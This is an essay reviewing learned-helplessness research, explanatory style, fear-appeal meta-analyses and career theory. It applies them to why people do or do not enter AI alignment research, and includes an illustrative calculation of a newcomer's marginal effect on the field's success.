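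Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, tested whether helplessness would carry over between quite different tasks. They ran four experiments with 24 students each. In the first stage, students either heard a tone, which only some of them could stop, or did puzzles in which they had to work out which feature of a pattern the experimenter had chosen as correct. The unsolvable version of the puzzles had no right answer, and the experimenter called out "correct" and "incorrect" on a fixed schedule. The second stage was either the sliding knob or 20 anagrams. All the anagrams were scrambled in the same order, so a student who saw how IARDT became TRIAD could solve the rest quickly.

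Uncontrollable noise made students worse at both the knob task and the anagrams, and unsolvable puzzles made them worse at the knob task. The puzzles had no significant effect on anagrams at first, but they did when Hiroto and Seligman repeated the experiment with four puzzles instead of three. This last finding is less convincing than the rest because they strengthened the treatment after a null result and had only eight students in each group. The transfer from noise to anagrams is more informative, because a muscular habit learned from pressing a button could not interfere with unscrambling words.

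The comparison groups in the noise experiments heard the same tones as the helpless group, but the experimenter had told these students only to sit and listen. They did well afterwards, which suggests that uncontrollable noise at this mild intensity did no detectable harm unless people had been trying to stop it.

Hiroto and Seligman acknowledged that the students saw both stages as parts of one experiment, and that nobody knew whether any helplessness persisted outside the laboratory. Another difficulty is that students in the helpless groups said they had tried as hard as everyone else, whereas the theory holds that helplessness weakens the motive to try. These students were more frustrated, which might have interfered with their thinking without making them give up.

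### How people explain a failure

Hiroto and Seligman's helpless students blamed themselves and the unsolvable puzzles about equally, giving each explanation an average rating between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 7, so the experiment could not show which kind of blame caused helplessness. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) gave depressed and non-depressed students solvable or unsolvable puzzles and then tested them on anagrams. Depressed students who blamed their failure on the difficulty of the puzzles instead of their own incompetence did much better, which suggests that failure alone is not enough to make people helpless.

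Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, rebuilt the theory around such explanations, which psychologists call attributions. They classified the causes people give by whether they lie in the person or outside (internal or external), whether they will last (stable or unstable), and whether they affect much of life or only one part of it (global or specific). A student who has failed a statistics exam might think any of the following:

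| Cause | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, global | I'm not clever enough for university | Exams never measure what people know |
| Stable, specific | I have no head for statistics | This department sets unreasonable statistics papers |
| Unstable, global | I was exhausted that week | The heatwave ruined everything that week |
| Unstable, specific | I revised the wrong chapters | The paper had a misprint |

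In the reformulated theory, a stable cause makes helplessness last, a global cause spreads it to other activities, and an internal cause lowers self-esteem. A student who thinks she failed an exam because she isn't clever enough may give up her whole degree, while one who blames a misprint will probably resit. Abramson and colleagues also distinguished personal helplessness, in which people think others could succeed where they cannot, from universal helplessness, in which they think nobody could. The first resembles low self-efficacy, and the second resembles low response efficacy.

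Explanatory style is a person's habitual way of explaining bad events. Hiroto had already found something similar with a questionnaire on locus of control, which measures how far people think outcomes depend on their own actions. Students who attributed outcomes to luck or to other people were slower to respond to the tone. When the button did nothing, they pressed it a median of 5.5 times, compared with 21 for students who credited their own actions. But their rate of failing to escape was not significantly higher. Hiroto had also picked students from the two ends of the scale, which makes such differences look larger than they would in an ordinary class.

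Later work on explanatory style mostly concerned depression. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) describe its successor, hopelessness theory, in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*. The theory traces depression to the expectation that bad things will happen and that one can do nothing about them. They call the evidence that correcting people's explanations relieves depression "putative". Cause is hard to establish from surveys, since depression may itself make people explain their failures more bleakly.

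The classification also doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true. A student who decides that a rigged puzzle has no solution is right, and it is sensible for her to stop working on it. Her conclusion is a problem only if she applies it to puzzles that can be solved.

### Passivity as the default

In 2016, almost 50 years after their first experiments, Maier and Seligman reversed the theory. They now held that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged harm, not something it learns. An animal can learn that it has control, which stops the passivity.

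Both versions of the theory predict the 1967 results. In the original theory, only the yoked dogs learned something damaging. In the revised theory, the shocks pushed both groups towards passivity, and the dogs with a working panel learned something that protected them. Observing whether the dogs jumped could not distinguish the two versions, so the case for the reversal rests on experiments on rats' brains.

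In these experiments a rat sits in a small box with electrodes on its tail and can end each shock by turning a wheel with its front paws. A yoked rat receives identical shocks, but its wheel has no effect. Afterwards the yoked rats, like the dogs, are slow to escape in a shuttle box, and they are also more fearful.

The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of roughly 30,000 neurons in the rat's brainstem. Many of these neurons release serotonin into other parts of the brain, including the amygdala, where it increases fear, and an area of the midbrain, where it inhibits escape. Baratta and colleagues report that damaging the nucleus or blocking its activity prevented the usual effects of inescapable shock. Activating it with drugs produced the same effects in rats that had received no shocks.

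Shocks excite serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus whether or not the rat can stop the shocks. When the rat's own action ends the shock, neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex also become active. They stimulate inhibitory cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which quieten the serotonin neurons.

Researchers tested this account by separating actual control from the brain's response to it. When they silenced the prefrontal area, rats with a working wheel still learned to turn it and ended the shocks as quickly as before, but afterwards they were as passive as the yoked rats. When researchers activated the same area in rats with no control over the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. Neither result fits the original theory easily, because the rats' later behaviour depended on activity in the prefrontal cortex rather than on whether their actions had stopped the shocks.

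The circuit also explains why the passivity fades after two or three days. Uncontrollable shock makes certain receptors that normally restrain the dorsal raphe nucleus less sensitive, and this also lasts a few days. If the passivity came from a belief that nothing works, it should not wear off in that time.

Control did not reduce every effect of the shocks. Stress hormones rose as much in rats that could stop the shocks as in rats that could not, and both groups lost some of their liking for sugar water.

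### How earlier control protects later

Seligman and Maier found in 1967 that earlier practice at escaping shocks protected dogs from later helplessness. Nine dogs first practised escaping in the shuttle box, and the next day they received 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock. On the third day they escaped about as well as dogs that had been in the hammock without shocks. During the inescapable shocks, they also pressed the useless panels more than dogs without escape practice did. Another nine dogs received their first shocks in the same shuttle box but could not end them by jumping. They gained no protection, so the benefit came from having had control, not from familiarity with the box.

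Seligman and Maier called this immunisation, and experiments with rats show that it can last for weeks and protect against a different kind of stress. Adolescent rats that were able to control shocks at 35 days old resisted the effects of uncontrollable shocks 56 days later. In another experiment, control over shocks protected rats when a stronger rat defeated them a week later, even though different experimenters staged the defeat on a different floor of the building. Researchers prevented immunisation by silencing the prefrontal pathway during either the initial experience of control or the later uncontrollable stress. They concluded that controlling a stressor changes the pathway so that it later responds even to stress the animal cannot control.

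Almost all of this research used male rats. When Baratta and colleagues tested females, they found that control did not protect them. The females learned to turn the wheel just as well as the males, but they seemed to learn it as a habit, using a brain system that does not register whether an action causes a result. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex shifted them towards the system that does, and control then protected them too. In both sexes, learning to turn the wheel was not enough by itself to protect the rats. Nobody yet knows whether men and women differ in the same way.

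### Replications and objections

Experiments on people have not consistently reproduced the animal results. In *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*, Meine, Schüler and colleagues (2020) adapted the three-group design for humans, with a yoked group and an escape test modelled on the shuttle box. In their first study, people in the yoked group felt less in control than those who could end the unpleasant stimulation, but the groups did not differ afterwards in how much they explored or how often they escaped.

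Meine and colleagues then changed the procedure so that participants had to discover for themselves how to stop the stimulation, and compared 98 people with and without control. This time the yoked group, which had no control, reported more helplessness but became more active in the escape test. By the second half, however, they were escaping less efficiently than the other group. Unlike the dogs' passive waiting, this behavior would not look like giving up to a recruiter or employer.

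Perceived control may matter more to people than actual control. Meier and colleagues gave young adults electric shocks and bursts of noise, which some could stop and others could not, and asked them after every nine trials how much control they felt they had. How these ratings changed over time predicted participants' emotional reactions even after accounting for whether they really had control. The final sample of 168 was large for this field, but the grouping of people by their ratings was exploratory, and the researchers registered the study more than five years after collecting the data. Feeling bad might also lead people to rate their control lower.

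Brain scans provide some support for a human version of the circuit. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports the effect named in its title, and *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* links the expectation of control to the medial prefrontal cortex, the region involved in rats. Scans are much less direct evidence than switching neurons on and off, and Baratta and colleagues say it remains uncertain which part of the human prefrontal cortex corresponds to the rat region.

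Some psychologists reject the reversal. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) objects that laboratory rats have probably never had much control over anything, so they have no expectation of control to lose. On this view, real helplessness requires a person to expect success and then fail repeatedly, as a student might in a series of exams. The article proposes giving animals a long period of control followed by a long period without it. But that sequence closely resembles the immunisation experiments, in which earlier control made animals more persistent. An experiment would support the objection only if it showed that a long enough run of failures eventually reverses this protection.

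*Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) still gives the older account, in which animals learn helplessness from failed attempts to cope, and suggests teaching people a sense of control to counter helplessness. Hiroto and Seligman's results with students give some reason to keep that account for people. An unsolvable puzzle is hardly prolonged harm, and the students who merely listened to the noise were unaffected. The reversed theory is well supported for male rats under repeated shock, but it doesn't explain why a few unsolvable puzzles should make someone worse at stopping a noise.

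### Failed attempts and frightening arguments

The original theory requires a person to act repeatedly and find that her actions make no difference, and the revised theory requires prolonged harm that she cannot control. A fear appeal, such as an evening's reading about how AI may kill everyone, provides neither. The reader may end up frightened and convinced that nothing would help, but that belief comes from an argument, and the models of Rogers and Witte, not learned-helplessness theory, deal with such beliefs. A run of rejected applications would be closer to the conditions in the experiments.

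Hiroto's students responded more slowly after hearing that the task was a guessing game, so words can produce some of the effects of learned helplessness. Months of dread might also count as prolonged harm, but the experiments used shocks, noise and puzzles, and none tested whether worrying about a distant event has the same effect.

Helplessness and fear control also call for different remedies. Witte would give a frightened person convincing information about what works. A helpless dog could have discovered what worked on any trial, since one jump would have ended the shock, but even dogs that happened to jump often didn't learn from it. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, overcame the passivity by repeatedly forcing the dogs to make the movement that ended the shock. If a prospective researcher has become helpless in this sense, finishing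 a small project and seeing that it worked should help her more than assurances that the field needs her.

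## What the models predict for someone choosing alignment research

Rogers and Witte designed their models for decisions such as quitting smoking or using condoms. Applying them to a career means working out what each variable stands for when, say, a software engineer considers retraining as an alignment researcher. Her decision looks like this beside a typical health decision, getting vaccinated:

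| Variable | Getting vaccinated | Entering alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the disease? | How bad would an AI catastrophe be? |
| Susceptibility | How likely am I to catch it? | How likely is a catastrophe in my lifetime? |
| Response efficacy | Does the vaccine work? | Can the field succeed? Would my joining change the odds? |
| Self-efficacy | Can I get to the clinic? | Could I do this research and get a post? |
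| Response cost | An hour and a sore arm | Years of retraining, lost salary and the career I would have had |

Nearly all people who accept that AI could kill everyone will give severity the highest rating, as Witte's students did for AIDS. Differences in perceived threat will therefore come mostly from susceptibility, which depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon they expect it.

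### Two questions about the remedy

For a patient, whether the vaccine works and whether getting vaccinated will help are practically the same question, because the person who gets the injection gets the protection. The engineer has to judge separately whether the field will succeed and whether her joining it would help. If the field succeeds, she will be safe whether or not she contributed, and if it fails, 20 years of work won't protect her. She might be confident that other people will solve the problem without her, or she might expect the field to fail and still think she has an unusually useful skill. A single rating of response efficacy would not distinguish between these two judgments.

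Psychologists who study protest have run into the same problem. *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013) notes that people who are confident their group will succeed have little to gain from taking part themselves, yet are more likely to take part. It proposes a separate belief, participative efficacy, that one's own actions will make a difference to the group's effort. In three studies, this belief predicted collective action. The studies were correlational, so people may have decided to take part first and then persuaded themselves that their actions mattered.

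Researchers have also extended Witte's model to group action. *What motivates people to defend science* used it to study the 2017 March for Science, measuring self-efficacy and collective response efficacy. It cites earlier work in which people who scored higher on self-efficacy and response efficacy were more willing to sign petitions, contact officials and attend rallies about climate change. These actions take far less time than a change of career, so this is weak evidence about career choice. The terms also overlap. According to *Coaching for a Sustainability Transition*, psychologists have used "self-efficacy", "perceived effectiveness" and "response efficacy" for the same belief, that a person can bring about the result she wants.

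Threat and efficacy are also harder to separate in alignment than in a health campaign. People in the field often express the danger as a single overall probability of catastrophe, which includes a judgement about whether researchers will succeed. An engineer who hears "90 per cent" learns both that the threat is high and that collective efficacy is low. To raise only the perceived threat, a recruiter would have to give two figures, such as a 90 per cent risk if nobody works on alignment and 40 per cent if many capable people do.

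The engineer's self-efficacy depends partly on other people. She can test whether she can reproduce a published experiment, but an employer decides whether she gets a job. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes organisations that have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers and so hire people who need little supervision. An applicant who doubts that anyone will employ her may be right about the job market, and praise for her talent won't help.

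A 2026 essay on AI governance applied Witte's model to policymakers. Its writer argued that policymakers who see severe risks but distrust the available regulation will put off decisions or make symbolic gestures, and that many people favour a global moratorium because it is the only immediate remedy that seems likely to work. The argument rests on psychological theory and the history of American regulation, from railways to financial derivatives, and includes no data on recruits. A careers adviser who commented on the essay remarked that mid-career professionals are often deeply unsure how people without technical skills can contribute. This is a doubt about efficacy, but people who discuss their options with a careers adviser are still engaging with the subject.

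### How pessimism changes a newcomer's effect

A simple calculation shows how much doubts about the field should matter to someone deciding whether to join it. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real person's effect.

Let *p* be the probability that the field succeeds without her. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, and 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose her work adds a small amount *e* to the log-odds. A small change in *p* changes the log-odds by 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)] times as much, so turning this round gives her effect on the probability:

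Gain ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × *e*

Log-odds suit the problem because nobody knows how much good research the field needs to succeed. One extra researcher changes the outcome only if the field would otherwise fall just short. Someone who puts the chance of success at 50 per cent thinks a near miss is fairly likely, whereas someone who puts it at 1 per cent expects the field to miss by a long way. If uncertainty about the amount needed follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, a given amount of research adds the same amount to the log-odds of success whatever the initial chance.

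With *e* set at 0.001, the results are:

| Chance of success without her | Gain from joining | Gain if *e* = 0.001 | Compared with the gain at 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.0099*e* | 1 in 101,000 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.09*e* | 1 in 11,100 | 36% |
| 30% | 0.21*e* | 1 in 4,800 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.25*e* | 1 in 4,000 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.21*e* | 1 in 4,800 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.09*e* | 1 in 11,100 | 36% |

If the engineer's estimate of the chance of success falls by two-fifths, from 50 to 30 per cent, her own expected effect shrinks by only 16 per cent. At 10 per cent, success is a fifth as likely as at 50 per cent, but her effect is still more than a third as large. If her morale follows the chance of success, moderate pessimism will therefore damage it more than it weakens her reason for joining. Under extreme pessimism, at 1 per cent, her effect is only about a twenty-fifth of what it was at 50 per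 cent, and she has good reason to consider other uses of her time.

She also adds less when success is very likely, because the field will probably manage without her. Her effect is no larger at a 90 per cent chance of success than at 10 per cent. Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job for this reason, since he expects current methods to be enough. On this calculation, someone whose estimate drops from 90 to 50 per cent should become keener to join, even though the news is bad.

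All this assumes that *e* stays the same, but a pessimist may have reasons to lower it. If she thinks every current approach is worthless, her *e* is close to zero and the value of *p* hardly matters. Her *e* could even be negative. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that AI companies will use safety research to make their systems more powerful where they can, and that one more researcher at such a company probably wouldn't improve the odds much.

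Success may also depend on things that research can't influence. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* points out that any workable plan will probably need several things to go right. Suppose researchers have a 50 per cent chance of finding a solution, and companies and governments have a 20 per cent chance of using it properly. The overall chance of success is then 10 per cent. Her research improves only the chance of finding a solution, so the gain is 0.2 × 0.25*e*, or 0.05*e*, a little over half the figure in the table.

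Expert disagreement may lead her to think the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Her expected gain is then 0.13*e*, and about 96 per cent of it comes from the more hopeful 50 per cent case. She can sensibly plan her work around that case without believing it is the true one.

The calculation also helps explain moves from research to policy. If both kinds of work affect the same chance of avoiding catastrophe, *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies the effect of each, so a low *p* gives no reason to prefer policy. The better choice is whichever adds more to the log-odds. On this account, MIRI's change of direction makes sense because MIRI had become more pessimistic about research relative to international agreements. A low *p* matters when the engineer compares alignment with something unrelated, such as medical research or paying off her mortgage.

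If *e* is 0.001, the engineer has at most a 1-in-4,000 degree of control over whether the field succeeds, by the measure that learned-helplessness researchers used. A committed researcher and a fatalist could agree on this figure. The researcher has plenty of control over smaller outcomes, such as whether an experiment works, and she sees those outcomes every week.

### Short timelines and automated research

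AI may do the work before newcomers have learned how, which now gives them a further reason to doubt their usefulness. In March, Africa (2026) predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would do nearly all well-specified technical alignment work within 6 to 12 months. Such work includes running a standard set of tests on a new model and implementing an oversight method from a written description. Africa expected people to remain better than AI for at least 18 months at turning vague worries into precise questions and at judging which research is worth doing. Africa concluded that funders should stop paying people to run experiments and should invest heavily in researchers with good judgement.

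A newcomer usually has the skills that Africa expects to lose value and has had little chance to acquire the others. Mathematicians' skills may keep their value only a little longer. Africa tentatively expected well-defined mathematical work to be automated 6 to 12 months after experimental work, but also reported that the best model's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level problems, had risen from about 10 per cent to 37.5 per cent in a few months.

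Suppose the engineer needs two years to retrain. If people remain useful in technical alignment for ten years, she will have eight years to contribute, but if they remain useful for only four, she will have two. If every year counts equally, her *e* falls by three-quarters, nearly as much as it would if her estimate of success fell from 50 to 10 per cent. But the years may not count equally. Work done just before very capable systems arrive might matter most, and AI tools might let her run experiments that once needed a team.

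People considering the field have begun to ask publicly when humans should stop training for technical safety work. Established researchers have related doubts. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger says that many of them think they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, and that some feel work done without this access is less relevant. According to the article, safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are also discouraged by the time it takes to write papers.

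Neither Africa nor Transformer measured what newcomers expect, so it is unclear how common these doubts are or whether anyone stays away because of them. These doubts also differ from the doubt in Witte's model. An engineer who thinks AI will soon do alignment research better than she could has lost confidence in her own contribution, but she may be quite hopeful about the outcome and have less to fear than before.

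### Giving up at moderate odds

A well-known argument in the alignment field is that people give up on difficult projects far too readily. On this view, most people will persist through months of difficulty only if they are personally obsessed with a project or believe it has about a 70 per cent chance of success. Few ambitious projects are that likely to succeed, so a leader who wants to keep a team together must exaggerate the odds, have extraordinary charisma or pay very well.

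The 70 per cent figure is one person's impression, and nobody has measured it in alignment researchers. But a threshold anywhere near it would keep out people who could help. In the illustration, a newcomer's effect is 0.21*e* at both 70 and 30 per cent. If her *e* is the same in both cases, the difference she would make can't explain why she would join at 70 per cent but refuse at 30.

Critics reply that there may be nothing to correct. If someone has no passion for a project, isn't paid for it and doubts it will succeed, stopping is sensible. Using the examples of would-be restaurant owners and students, Econlib argues more generally that the risk of failure is a reason not to try, and that people with alternatives aren't cowards for choosing something easier.

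The most serious version of this reply is that people who seem unmotivated may doubt the project itself. Someone may find the case for a project dubious without being able to say why. She agrees politely, does no work, and blames her weak will when a friend asks. The friend then tries to motivate her, although she was never convinced. Months of failure can also be evidence that a problem has no solution or is badly posed, and it is often hard to tell such a problem from one that merely needs more work.

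The argument for perseverance works only for people who accept the danger and still think their work would help. The equal effects at 30 and 70 per cent give them a real reason to carry on. The argument doesn't work for someone who has learned from her failures that her own *e* is close to zero, and a recruiter can't easily tell the two groups apart by asking them.

Changing the goal may help people who do want to carry on. Product managers at technology companies have described choosing an intermediate goal that is useful in itself, almost certainly achievable and a step towards something harder. Another approach is to judge a series of attempts together. Ten independent projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one.

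*Fighting without hope* describes people who keep working on alignment without either method, even though they know that any given plan has only a small chance of success. If they are also frightened, Witte's model predicts that they will avoid the subject. Their persistence shows that avoidance isn't inevitable. It doesn't show how common avoidance is, because people who have turned away are less likely to write about their motivation on an alignment forum.

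### Defensive avoidance and reasoned withdrawal

An engineer who decides against alignment research may be protecting herself from fear, or she may have concluded that she would do more good, or simply live better, doing something else. Several observations would help to tell these apart:

| Observation | Defensive avoidance | Reasoned decision |
|---|---|---|
| Information about AI risk | She avoids it even when it is easy to get and relevant to her plans | She may read less, but doesn't mind hearing news |
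| Belief in the danger | It falls after she loses faith in the remedy, without new evidence | It stays the same, or falls because of an argument she can explain |
| Other responses to the same danger | She avoids these too | She may move to policy or security work, or give money |
| A credible new opening | She doesn't look into it | She reconsiders |

No single observation can establish whether someone is avoiding the subject of alignment. Someone who has taken a job in medical research has little practical reason to keep up with alignment papers, so reading fewer of them is weak evidence of avoidance. Refusing to discuss the subject with a friend, or feeling relieved when a conversation moves on from it, is stronger evidence.

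When the engineer dismisses the danger, the order of events helps to explain why. If she loses interest after a technical rebuttal convinces her that the risk is small, she has been persuaded in the ordinary way. Fear control is more plausible if she first concludes that nothing can be done and only later decides that the warnings were silly. She might reason that if the pessimists are right everyone is doomed anyway, so she may as well assume they are wrong. This can be a sound way to plan, because her work matters most if they are wrong. It becomes denial if she lowers her estimate of the danger for the same reason.

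Moving to other work on the same danger counts as danger control, but staying away from all such work isn't always avoidance. A person can accept the danger, judge every available response a poor use of her life and calmly choose something else. Extreme pessimism, a high response cost and a low *e* each make that choice reasonable in the calculation.

The two explanations can also be true of the same person. A frightened engineer who wants to stop thinking about AI will find it convenient that jobs are scarce and that machines may soon do the work. Both reasons may be correct, but if an interviewer asked why she left, she would give those reasons and not mention her fear.

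### Career choice without fear

Social cognitive career theory explains career choice without giving fear a special role. Lent, Brown and Hackett (1994) set out the theory in *Toward a Unifying Social Cognitive Theory of Career and Academic Interest* to explain how people develop interests, choose courses and careers, and perform and persist in them. *The perspectives of social cognitive career theory approach in current times* reduces its central ideas to three questions, "Can I do this?" (self-efficacy), "What will happen if I do this?" (outcome expectations) and "How much do I want to do this?" (goals).

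In this theory, people gain self-efficacy from their own successes, from watching others and from encouragement. Their physical and emotional state also affects it, so anxiety can lower an engineer's confidence. Self-efficacy and outcome expectations shape people's interests, which influence their choices. Support and barriers in their surroundings also matter. The theory has no equivalent of Witte's critical point, beyond which a stronger warning drives people away.

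Outcome expectations are broader than response efficacy. The engineer may expect alignment work to reduce the danger slightly, but she may also expect interesting problems, a decent salary and colleagues she admires. She could join for those reasons even if she thinks the field will probably fail, a choice that would be hard to explain by response efficacy alone.

The theory has considerable support. *Predictors of science, technology, engineering, and mathematics choice options* (2018) combined 143 studies from 1983 to 2013, with 196 separate samples. It used path analysis, which tests whether the correlations among several variables fit a proposed chain of influences. The model fitted the data well overall for women and men, and for racial or ethnic minority and majority groups, although some links differed in strength between groups. It also accounted for much of the variation in people's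 interests and career goals.

An earlier meta-analysis by Sheu, Lent and colleagues (2010) covered a wider range of occupations, using data from 1981 to 2008. It found better support for a model in which circumstances affect career goals partly through self-efficacy and outcome expectations than for one in which they affect goals only directly. In the better-supported model, a good mentor may make the engineer more likely to choose alignment partly by making her more confident that she can do it.

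These studies are closer to the engineer's decision than sunscreen experiments are, but they mostly concern intentions, their correlations can't show that confidence came before interest, and ordinary technical careers aren't aimed at preventing human extinction. Still, social cognitive career theory explains, without assuming fear, why people with little confidence stay out of alignment research. To show that Witte's model adds anything to this explanation, researchers would have to find that people with equally low efficacy become more avoidant as the threat increases.

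### Predictions to test

The theories and their rivals lead to these predictions about people who take the danger seriously:

1. Among people who doubt that anything would help, a more frightening account of AI risk will increase fear and avoidance and reduce interest in alignment work. This is Witte's prediction. Rogers's theory predicts low interest among them too, but little or no increase in avoidance.
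2. Convincing information about useful work will increase interest when the warning itself stays the same. On the strong efficacy hypothesis, people who hear the warning without that information will be less interested than people who heard no warning at all. On the weak hypothesis, the warning will merely have a smaller effect.
3. If people respond to the difference they would make, belief in their own contribution will predict applications better than belief that the field can succeed. If morale matters more, the field's prospects will be the better predictor.
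4. If fear control explains departures, people who leave will avoid news about AI, lower their estimates of the danger without new evidence and ignore other ways of reducing it.
5. If departures are reasoned, moderate pessimists will mostly stay, while people at either extreme will be more likely to leave. Pessimists who leave will still believe in the danger, and many will move to another response to it.
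6. If rejection produces learned helplessness, people who have failed repeatedly will pass up openings they could get, and an early success will protect them against later failures.
7. If social cognitive career theory is sufficient, then confidence, expected rewards, mentoring and money will predict who enters the field, and measuring fear will add little.
8. If a shortage of posts is the main obstacle, qualified applicants will outnumber places even when the public message is bleak, and many of those who left will return if somebody offers them a job.
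9. If automation is discouraging newcomers, doubts will be greatest among people whose skills AI can replace, however frightened or hopeful they are about the outcome.

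## What experiments on fear appeals found

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments that bear on two of these predictions: that a stronger warning puts off people who doubt the remedy, and that convincing information about the remedy makes them more willing to act. Most concern health. In a typical experiment, some students read a frightening leaflet, others read a mild one or nothing, and all then say what they intend to do.

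### The average effect

Tannenbaum and colleagues gathered their 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. For each sample, they compared the group that saw the most frightening message with the group that saw the least frightening alternative, which could be no message. They averaged the effects on whichever of attitudes, intentions and behaviour the experimenters had measured. The average effect was 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Their statistical checks found no sign that the collection was missing unpublished studies that found no effect.

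The messages produced much more fear than persuasion. In the 71 samples whose experimenters measured fear, the stronger message raised fear by one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00) but moved people towards the advice by only 0.30. The gap is wider for road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) reviewed 13 experiments and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.7. Yet the 27 driving samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection averaged only 0.11 for persuasion, with an interval that includes zero.

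In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the meta-analysis, calls the effect small and warns that fear appeals are not a cure-all. She also says that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change, but that figure is too high. By the formula her team used to convert odds ratios, an effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of change by about 1.7, so it can't double the probability. If 10 in every 1,000 people would act without a fear appeal, about 17 would act with one.

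Tannenbaum and colleagues estimate that about 85 per cent of the variation between samples reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, that figure and the width of the confidence interval imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 around the average effect of 0.29, and roughly a quarter of fear appeals would move people away from the advice. This calculation is rough, and Bigsby and Albarracín report much less variation in an overlapping set of studies. Still, it is a reason to qualify Tannenbaum and colleagues' conclusion that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. They tested the circumstances that existing theories propose, and the appeals that backfire may have something else in common.

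People's existing opinions might be part of the explanation. In Smart and Fejer's 1974 experiments, a warning about an invented drug had an effect of 1.66 on intentions, while warnings about marijuana had an effect of −0.05 on non-users and −0.17 on users.

### Warnings with and without a remedy

Fear appeals that included an efficacy statement, an assurance that the remedy works or that people can carry it out, had an average effect of 0.43 (interval 0.31 to 0.55). Those without one had an average effect of 0.21 (interval 0.13 to 0.29). This supports the weak efficacy hypothesis and counts against the strong one, which is that fear appeals without an efficacy statement backfire.

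However, the two averages mostly come from different experiments, so the messages may have differed in other ways, such as their topic. Some readers also needed no assurance that the remedy works. Most people already know that seat belts work, for example. The 0.21 average therefore probably includes many people who already trusted the remedy, and the prediction isn't about them.

Experiments that vary the efficacy information while keeping the warning the same give a better comparison. The collection includes several, among them experiments by Wong and Cappella, Muthusamy and colleagues, Ordoñana and colleagues, Self and Rogers, Smalec and Klingle, and Wurtele and Maddux. The table gives the effect of the frightening message at each level of efficacy:

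| Experiment | People in each comparison | Effect with low or no efficacy information | Effect with high efficacy information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wong and Cappella (2009) | 277 and 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Muthusamy and colleagues (2009) | 124 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| Ordoñana and colleagues (2009) | 45 and 47 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Self and Rogers (1990) | 42 | −0.55 | 0.64 |
| Smalec and Klingle (2000) | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
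| Wurtele and Maddux (1987) | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In four of the six experiments, the warning did nothing or seemed to backfire when efficacy was low, and worked better when it was high. But the negative results come from small groups. With 42 people, an effect of −0.55 has a confidence interval from about −1.2 to just above zero. Wong and Cappella's experiment, by far the largest, found almost no effect when efficacy was low. In the other two experiments, the warning didn't depend on high efficacy to work. Ordoñana and colleagues' tetanus warning worked about equally well whether efficacy was high or low, and Wurtele and Maddux's warning about not exercising had its largest effect on women who read nothing about the merits of exercise or their ability to take it up.

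In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that combined high and low threat with high and low efficacy, which makes at least four groups, and measured what people did. Only six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Giving frightened people better information about the remedy therefore had a larger effect than adding threat did for people who already trusted the remedy.

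### Why the reviews disagree

Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only if a pilot study shows that their campaign successfully raises efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work with or without efficacy statements. The results themselves are closer than these conclusions, as a comparison by Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, makes clear:

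| Review and outcome | Studies | With efficacy | Without efficacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, attitudes | 110 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, intentions | 161 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, behaviour | 70 | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Peters and colleagues, behaviour | 6 | 0.31 | −0.31 (not significant) |

The reviews differ little on fear appeals that include efficacy messages. When appeals lacked those messages, much of the persuasion that Tannenbaum and colleagues found was in people's stated intentions. They estimated that the effect on behaviour was half the effect on intentions, and could not rule out that it was zero.

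The remaining gap, between 0.14 and −0.31, probably has two causes. First, Peters and colleagues included only experiments that manipulated efficacy, so their low-efficacy groups include people whom a message had discouraged, whereas most of the samples without efficacy statements in the larger review had read nothing about efficacy. Second, an average of six studies is imprecise, and an analysis of seven studies by the same team put the effect without efficacy at −0.14.

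Brewer and colleagues interpreted both reviews as clear support for the weak hypothesis and reassurance that fear appeals without efficacy statements do not backfire. The smaller review does not justify so strong a conclusion. Its estimate of −0.31 is as far below zero as the effect under high efficacy is above it, and a non-significant result from six studies is compatible with both no effect and considerable harm. The larger review is better evidence against a general backfire, but it includes fewer people who really doubted the remedy.

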